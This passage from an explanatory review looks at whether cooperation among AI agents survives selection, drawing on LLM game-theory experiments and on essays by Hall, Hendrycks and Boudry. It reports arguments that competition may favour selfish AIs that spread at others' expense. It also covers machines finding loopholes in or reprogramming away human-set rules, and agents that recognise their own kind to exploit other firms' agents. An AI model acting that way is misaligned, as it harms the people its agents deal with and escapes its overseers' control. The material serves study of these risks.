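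Agents can also change who is connected to whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis had groups of people play a public goods game on a network. Simple bots that intervened in people's choice of partners increased cooperation, and they worked better than bots that played tit for tat. This is probably because of assortment, meaning that cooperators interacted more with each other. The new connections might also outlast the bots that helped create them, whereas a bot that rewards cooperators has to stay to keep rewarding them.

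### How people treat machines

Most of these models assume that a person responds to an agent as they would to another person with the same strategy. Experiments suggest that people often cooperate less with machines, which researchers call the *machine penalty*. Human drivers are also more likely to refuse right of way to self-driving cars than to other people.

The penalty isn't universal. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 participants in Japan with 604 from an earlier study in the United States. Each participant played one game, either a prisoner's dilemma or a game about trusting a partner with money, with a person or an AI agent. Americans cooperated significantly less with AI agents than with people, while Japanese participants treated the two alike.

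The earlier study found that Americans expected AI agents to be as cooperative as people but were more willing to exploit them than people, so distrust doesn't seem to explain the difference. Americans also felt bad about exploiting a person but not a machine, whereas Japanese participants felt much the same about both. An agent that helps everyone may therefore be especially easy to exploit in some countries.

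In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's character makes a difference. They preregistered the study and recruited 1,152 students in China. The students played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round, and exchanged messages before every choice. Players got 70 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10.

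Some students played with other people and some with agents based on GPT-4. The researchers gave the agents one of three characters:

- *Cooperative* agents cared about their partner's payoff as well as their own.
- *Selfish* agents cared only about their own payoff.
- *Fair* agents cared about both, but put themselves first.

*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) includes the full instructions given to the agents. These instructions didn't tell any agent which move to choose.

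Students who knew they were playing with machines cooperated with fair agents about as often as other students cooperated with people. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with cooperative agents, and less still with selfish ones. The pattern was the same when the researchers didn't say whether partners were people or machines.

Cooperative agents almost always cooperated, and students considered them more trustworthy than people, but many students still exploited them by agreeing to cooperate and then defecting. When asked what others in their group would do, students playing with cooperative agents were divided between expecting exploitation and expecting cooperation, while those playing with fair agents mostly expected cooperation.

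Fair agents sometimes broke their promises too, mainly to guard against a partner's possible defection or to avoid an unequal result. Across all the agents, people cooperated most with those that occasionally broke promises. This doesn't show that breaking promises increases cooperation, since the three characters also differed in what they said and how often they cooperated.

The results partly fit the models, since agents that helped everyone did worse than agents that withheld some help. But the models explain cooperation by payoffs, which can't explain why students cooperated with fair agents. Students never met the same partner twice, and defecting earned them 10 points more than cooperating if the agent cooperated and 30 more if it defected. An agent could respond to a student's messages but not to the student's move, which it hadn't yet seen. Students' beliefs about how other students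 behaved were the strongest predictor of whether they cooperated, so the fair agents may have encouraged cooperation by making it seem normal.

That effect might fade over time. Ten rounds are too few to show whether people would eventually learn to exploit fair agents, especially if they could see defectors earning more. Students in the experiment saw only their own and their partners' results.

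### Who pays for the agents

Fixed agents avoid the evolutionary objection because their payoffs don't affect their numbers. But those payoffs still affect their owners, who may want to change or remove the agents.

Samaritans earn little at first. If they make up 10% of a population in which everyone else defects, each Samaritan earns 0.3 per encounter and each defector earns 1.3. Once everyone cooperates, a Samaritan earns 3, but its owner could get 4 by making it defect. A profit-seeking firm would therefore always have a reason to replace its Samaritans with defectors. Keeping them would take a law, a public subsidy or an owner willing to forgo the extra income.

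Discriminating agents cost their owners less because, when they judge correctly, they earn 1 from each defector and 3 from each cooperator. As long as these agents make up more than a third of the population and treat other agents as they treat people, an owner who switches an agent to defection loses money.

But an owner can save the resources spent on judging partners by switching to an agent that helps everyone. If everyone is cooperating, the new agent earns the same 3 from its encounters. Owners who do this are second-order free riders. If enough owners switch, discriminating agents fall below one third and defecting becomes advantageous again. Indirect invasion is then possible because owners change the agents, even if agents don't copy each other.

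Current models largely leave out the AI agents' own payoffs. Booker and colleagues assume that the AI bears no cost for punishing defectors, and Hintze and Adami count only the human players' payoffs. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that even small numbers of agents with fixed behaviour can strongly affect how people behave, but adds that researchers still need to model how AI owners interact and how regulation changes.

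### What happens when the agents leave

In the one-shot game, cooperation disappears once the agents are removed, because defectors again earn more than cooperators. Suppose 99% of people are cooperating when the designer removes the agents. The equation for large populations implies that at β = 1, cooperation falls to 1% after each person has had about 20 chances to copy someone. At β = 0.1, this takes about 184 chances. In the public goods game, the threshold returns to 5 as soon as the mirroring agents are gone.

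Repeated games are more promising because people can keep cooperation going themselves once it has started. At δ = 0.75, a designer could add enough tit-for-tat agents to pass the one-sixth threshold, wait until more than a sixth of people are also playing tit for tat, and then remove the agents.

Keeping the agents in the population permanently would also protect against drift. If tit-for-tat agents always make up more than 4/9 of the population, rare defectors can't gain even if every person has become an unconditional cooperator. This is an answer to the evolutionary objection, since the designer would not have to monitor people and replace those who have stopped retaliating.

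The protection makes it more dangerous to withdraw the agents later, though. People don't need to retaliate while the agents do it for them, so unconditional cooperation can spread by drift, or by selection if retaliating takes any effort. Removing the agents then would leave people defenceless. A designer who intends the agents to be temporary should therefore remove them while people still retaliate, and check this by watching how people respond to an occasional defection.

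## What happens when language-model agents compete and are copied

Agents with fixed strategies avoid selection only while their owners don't change or replace them. Many owners will probably copy whatever setup earns more. Since 2024, researchers have simulated this copying with strategies that language models wrote or played. Cooperation did well in some of these experiments and collapsed in others, even with the same model.

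### Copying in a population of twelve

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) used three prompts to have ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The direct prompt described the game, the refining prompt also made the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt, and the disguised prompt presented the game as something else, such as a trade negotiation. For each prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in English, and ChatGPT-4o turned them all into Python. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

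The cooperative and neutral strategies were hard to tell apart. Most of them opened with cooperation and then played something like tit for tat. The aggressive strategies usually opened with a defection.

Willis and colleagues then ran a *Moran process*, a model of selection in small populations named after Patrick Moran, who published it in 1958. It replaces one agent at a time:

1. Every agent plays a match against every other agent.
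2. The program picks one agent to copy, with a chance proportional to its total payoff.
3. The copy replaces a randomly chosen agent.
4. The process repeats until all agents are of the same type.

Each population had 12 agents, which were aggressive, cooperative or neutral. If payoffs made no difference, a type that starts with four agents would take over in 33% of runs, and a type that starts with eight would take over in 67%. If a type takes over less often than this, that suggests selection worked against it.

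Based on the published payoffs, when there are four agents of each type, all using ChatGPT-4o's strategies from the direct prompt, an aggressive agent averages 2.08 per round and the others average 2.47. The next copy is therefore aggressive 30% of the time, instead of the 33% that equal payoffs would give. This small disadvantage builds up over many replacements, and aggression took over in only 14 of 100 runs.

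The outcome also depends on the starting mix. The same aggressive strategies average 1.81 against each other, while cooperative ones average only 1.55 against them, so aggressive agents do better when nearly everyone else is aggressive. With eight aggressive agents and two of each other type, all three types average 1.94, so selection favours none of them at the start. Aggression took over in 66% of these runs, almost exactly the 67% expected by chance. The tipping point is therefore where non-aggressive agents make up about one third of the population, compared with one sixth for tit for tat against unconditional defectors at δ = 0.75.

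Chance has a large effect in populations of only 12. Under the refining prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned less than the others against every type of opponent. They still took over in 19% of runs that started with equal numbers of each type, which would almost never happen in a population of hundreds.

### Newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 500 runs per condition. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) then tested four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. The table shows how often aggression took over. Each range covers all the models in a group and all three prompts. "Mistakes" means that each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

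| Starting population | Chance level | Two older models | Four newer US models | Four Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal shares, no mistakes** | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% | 1–23% |
| **Equal shares, mistakes** | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% | 25–44% |
| **Aggressive majority, no mistakes** | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% | 17–70% |
| **Aggressive majority, mistakes** | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% | 55–80% |

When strategies started in equal proportions and made no mistakes, aggression did worse than chance for all ten models. The results for Qwen3-Max show why. Under the direct prompt, its cooperative strategies let an opponent exploit them once and then never cooperated with that opponent again. Its aggressive strategies therefore averaged 1.004 per round against them, the same as earning 5 once and 1 in each of the other 999 rounds.

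Retaliation deters less in short games, so these figures may be too encouraging for agents that deal with each other only a few times.

The refining prompt made aggression more competitive in every newer model. Before refinement, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned 61% as much as its cooperative ones, averaged over all opponents. Afterwards they earned 91% as much, and the rate at which they took over when they started in the majority rose from 12% to 59%.

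The refined strategies were also much less aggressive. Two refined strategies averaged 2.43 against each other, compared with 1.00 for two unrefined ones, so a population they took over would get most of the benefit of cooperation. Takeover rates can exaggerate how bad the outcome is, because such a population still counts as a victory for aggression.

Models differed considerably in how often aggression took over. Under the direct prompt, with equal starts and no mistakes, it took over in 1–2% of runs for Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.5 but 8–9% for GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the study of US models, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest takeover rates when runs started with an aggressive majority and included mistakes. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) saw a similar pattern in evolutionary tournaments without a Moran process, with Gemini models aggressive and OpenAI models cooperative.

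Some of the differences between US models could come from coding ability, because each company's model translated its own strategies into Python. *Not a Monolith* removed this problem by using GPT-5.4 Mini to translate the strategies of all four Chinese models. When Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 retranslate about a tenth of the strategies, the rate at which aggression took over changed by at most 4 percentage points.

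Another weakness of both studies is that each model wrote only one set of 75 strategies per prompt, apart from separate sets for games with mistakes. Running the process 500 times shows precisely how those strategies compete, but another set from the same model might do better or worse.

### Mistakes weaken selection

Aggressive strategies took over more often when agents made mistakes. Willis and colleagues suggest that mistakes make deliberate defection harder to identify. If nobody makes mistakes, a defection after a run of cooperation must be deliberate, but otherwise it might be an accident, which makes retaliation harder to justify.

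The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation for much of the change, which is that mistakes nearly eliminate the cooperative agents' advantage. With equal numbers of each type of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies from the refining prompt, a cooperative agent earns 23% more than an aggressive one when there are no mistakes. With mistakes, it earns only 1% more, because cooperative agents' payoffs against each other fall from 2.86 to 2.05. Selection then barely favors cooperation over aggression, and aggression's takeover rate rose from 16% to 37%, close to the 33% expected by chance.

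In this case, mistakes destroyed most of the gains from cooperation without making aggression profitable, so luck and the starting mix of agents largely decided the outcome. An aggressive majority would therefore probably prevail, but a designer could make cooperation the likely outcome by starting with mostly cooperative agents.

Weaker selection can't explain every result. GLM-5.1's strategies from the disguised prompt led to aggressive takeovers in 80% of runs that began with an aggressive majority, above the 67% expected by chance. In runs with equal starts and mistakes, Qwen3-Max's strategies from the direct prompt led to aggressive takeovers 44% of the time, although its rate was the lowest of any model in runs without mistakes. Strategies that never forgive a defection do very well when every defection is deliberate but badly when some are accidental.

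### Anonymous groups

Agents that meet in pairs can retaliate against a defector without hurting anyone else. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups where retaliation also hurts others. They simulated 512 users, who each picked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini as an AI assistant and told it to be either collective or selfish, which made six types. The assistant then used one of 512 strategies the model had written for that instruction.

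In every generation, each user played four games in random groups. Each user then compared their payoff with that of another user chosen at random, and sometimes copied that user's model and instruction. Copying was more likely when the other user's payoff was higher, but even at the largest possible difference the probability was only 73%. Random mutation changed a model or an instruction about two or three times per generation. The researchers ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations each for every game and group size.

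The games lasted 20 rounds. After each round, players learned how many others had cooperated but not which ones. There were three games:

- In the *public goods game*, players could contribute 1 to a fund, which doubled the contributions and split the total equally.
- In the *collective-risk game*, each player had 1 to keep or contribute, and everyone received 2 if at least half the group contributed.
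- In the *common-pool game*, players harvested a shared stock that grew back if they showed restraint but disappeared for good if everyone took as much as possible.

The next table shows average welfare over the last 100 generations, on a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 65% | 4% |
| **Collective risk** | 57% | 23% |
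| **Common pool** | 91% | 15% |

The large groups' 23% for collective risk shows that they had in effect stopped cooperating, since a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributed would score 24%. That score is above zero because the worst outcome in the game occurs when the group falls one contribution short and the contributors lose their money for nothing.

Larger groups make cooperation less attractive. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back 0.50 of each unit in a group of 4 but 0.03 in a group of 64. Each player's choice is also a smaller share of what the others see, falling from a third to one sixty-third, so a defector has much less reason to fear a response. To retaliate, a player has to stop contributing altogether, which hurts cooperators as much as defectors.

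Willis and colleagues offer another explanation for the better results in small groups. Some groups of 4 will by chance consist entirely of collective users, who then do very well and attract imitators. But the results hardly changed when users played 16 games per generation instead of 4, which reduces the effect of chance. The stronger incentives to reciprocate in small groups are probably at least as important.

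The change of game, rather than the models becoming less cooperative, seems to be the main reason selfish strategies did better here than in the pairwise experiments, although the instructions also differed between the two studies. GPT-5.4 Mini was among the models whose cooperative strategies did best in pairs, with aggression taking over in only 2% of runs from equal starts under the direct prompt. But in groups of 64, its selfish version made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game.

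As in the pairwise experiments, labels predicted behaviour poorly. When Willis and colleagues made selection four times stronger, selfish Gemini assistants grew to 87% of the population in the common-pool game with groups of 4. Welfare still rose to 94%, because Gemini's selfish strategies harvested with restraint in small groups. In groups of 64, cooperation remained poor at every selection strength they tried.

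The researchers caution that their simulation leaves out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and anything else users care about besides payoffs. Their assistants also couldn't talk to each other or build reputations. The study therefore shows what imitation may lead to without the cooperation mechanisms described earlier, and the researchers conclude that large groups are likely to need them.

### Winning by doing less badly

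Population size is distinct from group size, and a larger population can help cooperation. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) kept the group size at six and varied the number of agents in the population.

Huynh and colleagues had five models play 3,950 collective-risk games, some with copies of themselves, some with other models and some with simple scripted players. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes at least 120 in total, or 20 each if split equally, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a catastrophe with probability *p*, and everyone loses what they have left.

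Most of the models contributed about 20 whatever the risk. Four of the five contributed even at zero risk, when doing so only wasted money. Three of those four contributed much less at zero risk when the prompt said that only their own payoff mattered. Their usual behaviour may therefore reflect a habit of paying a fair share more than a judgement about the stakes. Huynh and colleagues also cite a study in which models cooperated more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma as the payoffs grew, contrary to evolutionary predictions.

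Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 per round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Suppose it does this in a group with five agents that contribute 20 each, and missing the target carries a 90% risk of catastrophe. The group collects 118, which is 2 short. Qwen still has 22 and the others have 20 each, but each agent has only a 10% chance of keeping what it has left, so the expected payoff is 2.2 for Qwen and 2.0 for each of the others. If Qwen had contributed 2 in the last round, it would have kept 20 for certain, so holding back made it much worse off but still slightly better off than its partners.

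Whether such behaviour spreads depends on who agents are compared with. Huynh and colleagues used the average payoffs from their games to calculate which model would prevail if agents tended to copy higher earners and new models rarely arrived. In a population of six, everyone plays in the same group, so the agent that contributes least always looks the most successful. Selection favoured Qwen, and at 90% risk, groups would then reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model were chosen at random.

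In a population of 30, a Qwen agent in a failed group also competes with agents whose groups succeeded. At 50% and 90% risk, selection then favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly 20 almost every time. This change occurred in populations as small as seven or eight agents. At 10% risk, Qwen prevailed in both populations.

Different models won when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the candidates. But the basic effect applies to any ranking by relative performance. If a company has agents play together and keeps the top scorer, it may select an agent that harms everyone, including its owner. Comparing agents across many separate groups reduces this risk.

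### When copies differ from the original

In all these experiments, selection worked on a fixed list of types. Other researchers have let models write new strategies as the population evolves. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) did this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* with the *donor game*, in which one agent decides how much of its money to give another, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Agents never met the same partner twice, but donors could see how the recipient had behaved recently.

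Each of the ten generations had 12 agents. After 12 rounds, the six richest survived into the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved the highest payoffs, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Claude agents developed increasingly elaborate ways of punishing free riders and did better still when they could pay to punish. GPT-4o agents became more distrustful over time.

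All three models are now old, so their ranking is weak evidence about current ones. The variation between runs may matter more. The same model could end up with very different levels of cooperation depending on the strategies its first agents happened to write. A designer who tests a population only once could therefore get a misleading result.

Later experiments had mixed results. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* let the prompts of 50 GPT-4o agents replicate and mutate for 100 generations while they played the repeated prisoner's dilemma on various networks. Cooperation persisted in English, French and Hindi, but its stability depended heavily on the structure of the network. According to Huynh and colleagues, Celiktemel and colleagues (2026) found that evolving prompts collapsed into defection when selection acted on individuals but remained cooperative when it acted on whole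 groups.

It can be hard to tell whether selection caused such changes. A model asked to rewrite a prompt may tend to make it friendlier or more suspicious, so cooperation could rise or fall even if payoffs had no influence. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they couldn't rule this out.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested how selection changes populations of language-model agents. They gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their system prompts. Agents earned money for each answer, and those that went bankrupt were replaced by new agents with rewritten versions of successful agents' prompts. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for each token of output (roughly a word or part of a word). In a third condition, the researchers removed agents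 at random and copied random survivors, so there was no selection.

After 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined wrong answers. In the market that charged for tokens, output halved and accuracy fell to 10%, because shorter prompts and answers left out the working. The payment rules didn't reward wrong answers, and the agents didn't know the rules. Without selection, average accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this increase was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting itself may have favoured more careful prompts. The fall in accuracy under token charges is therefore hard to attribute to rewriting.

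This wasn't a cooperation game, but it suggests one way cooperation could become fragile. An instruction to check a partner's record uses tokens in every encounter and brings no benefit while everyone cooperates. If agents pay for tokens, selection could remove that instruction, much as even a small payoff penalty for complexity removes the ability to retaliate in van Veelen and García's model. Owners trying to save money could unintentionally make their agents easy to exploit.

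### Which experiments could reveal an indirect invasion

An experiment can reveal an indirect invasion only if it lets overly trusting strategies spread and then lets defectors enter. The main experiments differ in whether they allow this.

| Experiment | What agents copy | What can enter later |
|---|---|---|
| **Willis, Du and colleagues; Zúñiga Bolívar** | An attitude | Nothing |
| **Willis, Zhao and colleagues** | A model and an instruction | The same six types |
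| **Huynh and colleagues** | A model | The same five models |
| **Vallinder and Hughes** | Ideas from written strategies | Newly written strategies |
| **Pilgrim and colleagues** | A prompt | Rewritten prompts |

The Moran experiments can't show an indirect invasion. Once the aggressive agents are gone, cooperative and neutral agents can replace each other by drift because they earn nearly the same, but the aggressive agents can't return to invade the resulting population. An especially trusting strategy can't spread either, because agents copy only an attitude and pick a new strategy with that attitude for every match. Willis and colleagues chose this design to avoid selection among strategies with the same attitude. CoopEval's replicator dynamics also never introduced new competitors. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) uses the same dynamics to test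 how well language-model agents withstand groups of hostile ones.

The experiment with 512 users lets selfish types return, but users copy a type rather than a particular strategy, so a trusting strategy still can't spread through imitation. Huynh and colleagues assume that each new model either takes over or dies out before the next arrives. Their calculation could therefore capture an invasion after a trusting model has taken over completely, but not one that begins when trusting agents make up only 56% of the population.

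Experiments in which strategies are rewritten are better suited to the question. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* and Vallinder and Hughes's donor game both allow new strategies to appear in a setting where agents can choose whether to cooperate. But ten generations is a short time for drift, since even the 200 in Fogel's simulations were too few.

Researchers could check for warning signs before cooperation collapses by regularly copying the whole population, adding a few defectors to the copy and measuring how much the defectors earn. If defectors earn more with each test while the original population continues to cooperate, its agents are losing the ability to retaliate. Because the test uses a copy, it wouldn't reduce cooperation in the original population or alert its agents.

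A second version of the experiment, with random copying as in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, would show whether models tend to add or remove retaliation when they rewrite a strategy. If rewriting tends to make agents more forgiving, unconditional cooperators could spread much faster than they would by drift. If it tends to add safeguards against defectors, collapse by the most obvious route would be much less likely.

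## Whether selection among AI systems resembles natural selection

In simulations of language-model agents, researchers decide in advance that successful agents will spread. Outside simulations, the evolutionary objection depends on what people do with their agents. It holds only if agents differ in how they treat each other, those that earn more gain users faster, and new variants keep appearing. If new variants stopped appearing, competition would only select among the agents that designers had already released, and no newcomer could exploit a population that had become too trusting.

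### An ethics that machines would want to keep

The worry that designed behaviour won't last is older than language models. In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall (2000) argued against building special rules about humans into intelligent machines, like Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, because machines smarter than their makers would find loopholes or reprogram themselves. Hall thought they needed an ethics "as valuable to them as it is for us". They would probably want to build smarter machines in turn, which would put them in the position humans are in now.

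Hall explained where such an ethics could come from by comparing moral codes to languages. People have an instinct for learning a code, and which one they learn depends on their society. Codes often require people to act against their own interests, notably in situations like the prisoner's dilemma. The codes survive because societies with good ones prosper, and other societies imitate them or lose out to them.

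Near the end of the essay, Hall says he thinks machines would evolve consciences for themselves, given long enough. But there would be many societies of AIs, and most would die out because poor ethics made them waste their time fighting each other. Hall would rather have people design consciences into machines, and he expects machines as intelligent as people to see the value of having one.

So Hall accepts that selection acts on machines but thinks it favours cooperation in the end. A society of cooperators earning 3 each outgrows a society of defectors earning 1 each, but a defector who gets in among the cooperators earns 4. Competition between societies can outweigh the defector's advantage only if the societies stay mostly separate and the failing ones disappear quickly, but agents that all deal with each other over the internet are closer to a single society.

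Hall's phrase "valuable to them" is also ambiguous, because a conscience may be valuable to machines as a group even though each machine would gain by losing its own. A machine has a self-interested reason to keep its conscience only if losing it would make that machine worse off. A mediator that defects against anyone who doesn't use it meets this standard. Tit for tat doesn't quite meet it, because unconditional cooperators can do just as well.

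### Hendrycks's two premises

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, because natural selection is likely to shape AI and tends to produce selfishness. By "selfish" he means that they will behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense, whatever their motives.

Hendrycks supports the first premise with the conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI seems to meet these conditions, since firms build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever sells. Competition also puts restrained agents at a disadvantage. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so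 the less scrupulous agent may outdo its rivals.

The second premise is that altruism evolves in nature only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or between partners who can return favours. Humans aren't related to AIs, and Hendrycks expects that AIs far more capable than people would gain little by trading favours with them.

Hendrycks's argument is about how AIs will treat people. He thinks reciprocity could well develop among the AIs themselves and leave humans out. The evolutionary objection shares his first premise but doesn't need his second, because it relies on results about a particular game rather than on a general tendency towards selfishness.

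In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen complained that the argument was entirely verbal, although biology and economics have many models that could test it. Models of the repeated prisoner's dilemma suggest that his complaint is fair, because whether selection favours selfishness in them depends on details such as the share of agents that initially play tit for tat. A designer may be able to choose some of those details.

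### What breeders select for

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that these are minimal and that a process can meet them while looking little like evolution in the wild. The most important difference is that people direct AI development. They compare AIs to domesticated animals, which breeders can select for obedience and gentleness. Even intense competition between firms needn't produce aggressive AIs if customers want docile ones.

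*Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, from Human Progress, makes the same case using dogs as an example. Breeders rarely let a dog that attacks people reproduce. They bred pit bulls and rottweilers for aggression, but toward other animals, not their owners.

Domesticated agents could still defect against each other, much as a pit bull can be loyal to its owner and dangerous to others. An owner wants a loyal agent, but may be happy for it to take advantage of everyone else. An obedient agent told to earn as much as possible will defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Domestication is therefore a good answer to Hendrycks, who fears that AIs will turn on people, but a weak answer to the objection that defectors would invade.

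In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Developers and customers share that control over AI agents, since developers decide which agents to release and customers decide which to keep using. Each customer may prefer an agent slightly more ruthless than the others.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, adds that a deployed model has no stake in its own survival, because its future doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and not on whole systems struggling to survive. This is a reason to doubt that AIs will acquire an instinct for self-preservation, but the replicator dynamics doesn't require one. It requires only that more successful strategies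 are copied more often, as when shops copy profitable price lists.

### Where new variants come from

Boudry and Friederich also ask what would take the place of mutation. They report that DNA copying in complex cells introduces at most about one error per ten billion base pairs per generation. Computers can copy files perfectly, so a million copies of a model are normally identical. Variation among AI agents comes mostly from people, as developers release new versions and users rewrite instructions or connect their agents to different tools.

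Deliberate changes, unlike random mutations, tend to have a direction. Hall observed that when people tinker with their own moral codes, they start by bringing them into line with self-interest, and owners may do the same to their agents. In simulations, a population sometimes becomes trusting enough for defectors to invade, but recovers before one happens to appear. Foresight removes that delay, because a person who notices that nobody retaliates can write a defector the same day.

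Developers can also look ahead and restore retaliation before anyone exploits its absence. But they have less reason to act than someone who writes a defector. The defector's author keeps the proceeds, while a firm that makes its agents retaliate protects everyone, including competitors whose agents don't.

Another difference is that animals mostly inherit traits from their parents, while AI developers borrow ideas from anyone. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as lineages mix in this way. That matters less for the evolutionary objection, because the replicator dynamics can describe imitation, and imitators can copy anyone. Borrowing only part of an agent could speed up an indirect invasion. A firm that copies a rival's friendly negotiating instructions but not its list of known cheats may create an unconditional cooperator in one step.

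### How much time control over variation buys

A rough calculation shows what a designer could gain by slowing or screening changes. Take a population of N tit-for-tat agents that never make mistakes, with δ = 0.75. If each agent changes with probability *u* per generation, and a share *v* of the changes produce unconditional cooperators, then an average of N*uv* new unconditional cooperators appear each generation.

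A neutral mutant's share is as likely to rise as to fall. One that starts at 1/N therefore reaches 5/6 of the population before dying out with probability (1/N) ÷ (5/6), or 6/(5N). By then tit for tat is down to one sixth, and defectors can take over completely. The average wait for a mutant that gets this far is

1 ÷ (N*uv* × 6/(5N)) = 5/(6*uv*) generations.

García and van Veelen's simulations used a mutation rate of 0.0001. If one mutation in ten produces an unconditional cooperator, a successful mutant takes about 83,000 generations to appear. In a population of 1,000, it then takes roughly another 1,300 generations to spread.

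Halving the rate of change doubles the wait before cooperation collapses, and a test that catches nine out of ten overly trusting variants makes the wait ten times as long. Only a perfect test would keep unconditional cooperators from eventually causing a collapse, and collapse can also happen in other ways. Calendar time also depends on how long a generation lasts. If users reconsider their choice of agent once a week, 83,000 generations take 1,600 years, but if programs copy each other every minute, they take 58 days.

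Population size cancels out of the formula because a larger population produces more mutants but gives each a smaller chance of taking over. Population size matters a great deal, however, once the payoffs differ slightly. Suppose agents sometimes make mistakes, and unconditional cooperators therefore spread 0.5% less effectively than retaliators. By the standard formula for drift against selection, this reduces an unconditionally cooperative mutant's chance of taking over by about 40% in a population of 100, but by a factor of about 2,000 in a population of 1,000. If leaving out retaliation instead saves enough money to give the mutant a 0.5% advantage, its chance in a population of 1,000 is ten times that of a neutral mutant.

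Users also choose agents for their price, speed and how well they write emails, so differences in what agents earn from other agents have less effect on which ones users pick. If those earnings account for only a tenth of what users compare, defectors spread more slowly. But any advantage that retaliators have also shrinks to a tenth, so chance plays a larger part in which agents spread.

All these figures assume blind change. If firms trim their agents to cut costs, *v* could be close to 1, and many agents could change at once.

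### Whether screening would work

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. Boudry replied that breeders firmly control today's AIs. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) answered that breeding can go wrong too, because developers can judge complex systems only by their behavior and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

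Boudry replies that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. That is true, but testing an agent is harder than seeing whether a dog bites, because a developer has to provoke the agent to find out whether it retaliates. Rare weaknesses are even harder to find. If an agent deals properly with defectors except in a situation that comes up once in 1,000 tests on average, a developer who runs 1,000 tests has a 37% chance of never seeing it fail.

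Regulators would also need to know when screening is worthwhile. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable thresholds and an "evolvability risk assessment" for AI deployments. For cooperation, such an assessment could estimate how often agents change, what share of those changes remove retaliation, and how strongly users respond to payoffs.

### A few models with very many users

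Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that software is cheap to duplicate, so developers can spread the cost of training a model over millions of copies. A few firms may therefore decide how most agents behave.

This can have an effect like assortment. Suppose one firm supplies a share *s* of all agents, gives them all the same strategy, and cares about their average payoff. In the one-shot dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, assume that everyone else's agents cooperate. If the firm's agents defect, they get 1 from each other and 4 from the rest, for an average of 4 − 3*s*. Cooperating earns 3, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 1/3. The threshold is the same if everyone else defects. A firm with 40% of the market would earn less if its agents defected, because they would so often meet each other.

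The benefit disappears if the firm's agents can recognise one another. They can then cooperate among themselves and defect against the rest, which earns 4 − *s* when other firms' agents cooperate, more than 3 at any market share below 100%. A few large firms could end up with agents that cooperate with their own kind and exploit other firms' agents. An individual customer can still gain by switching to an agent that always defects, since one customer's choice hardly affects how often such agents meet each other.

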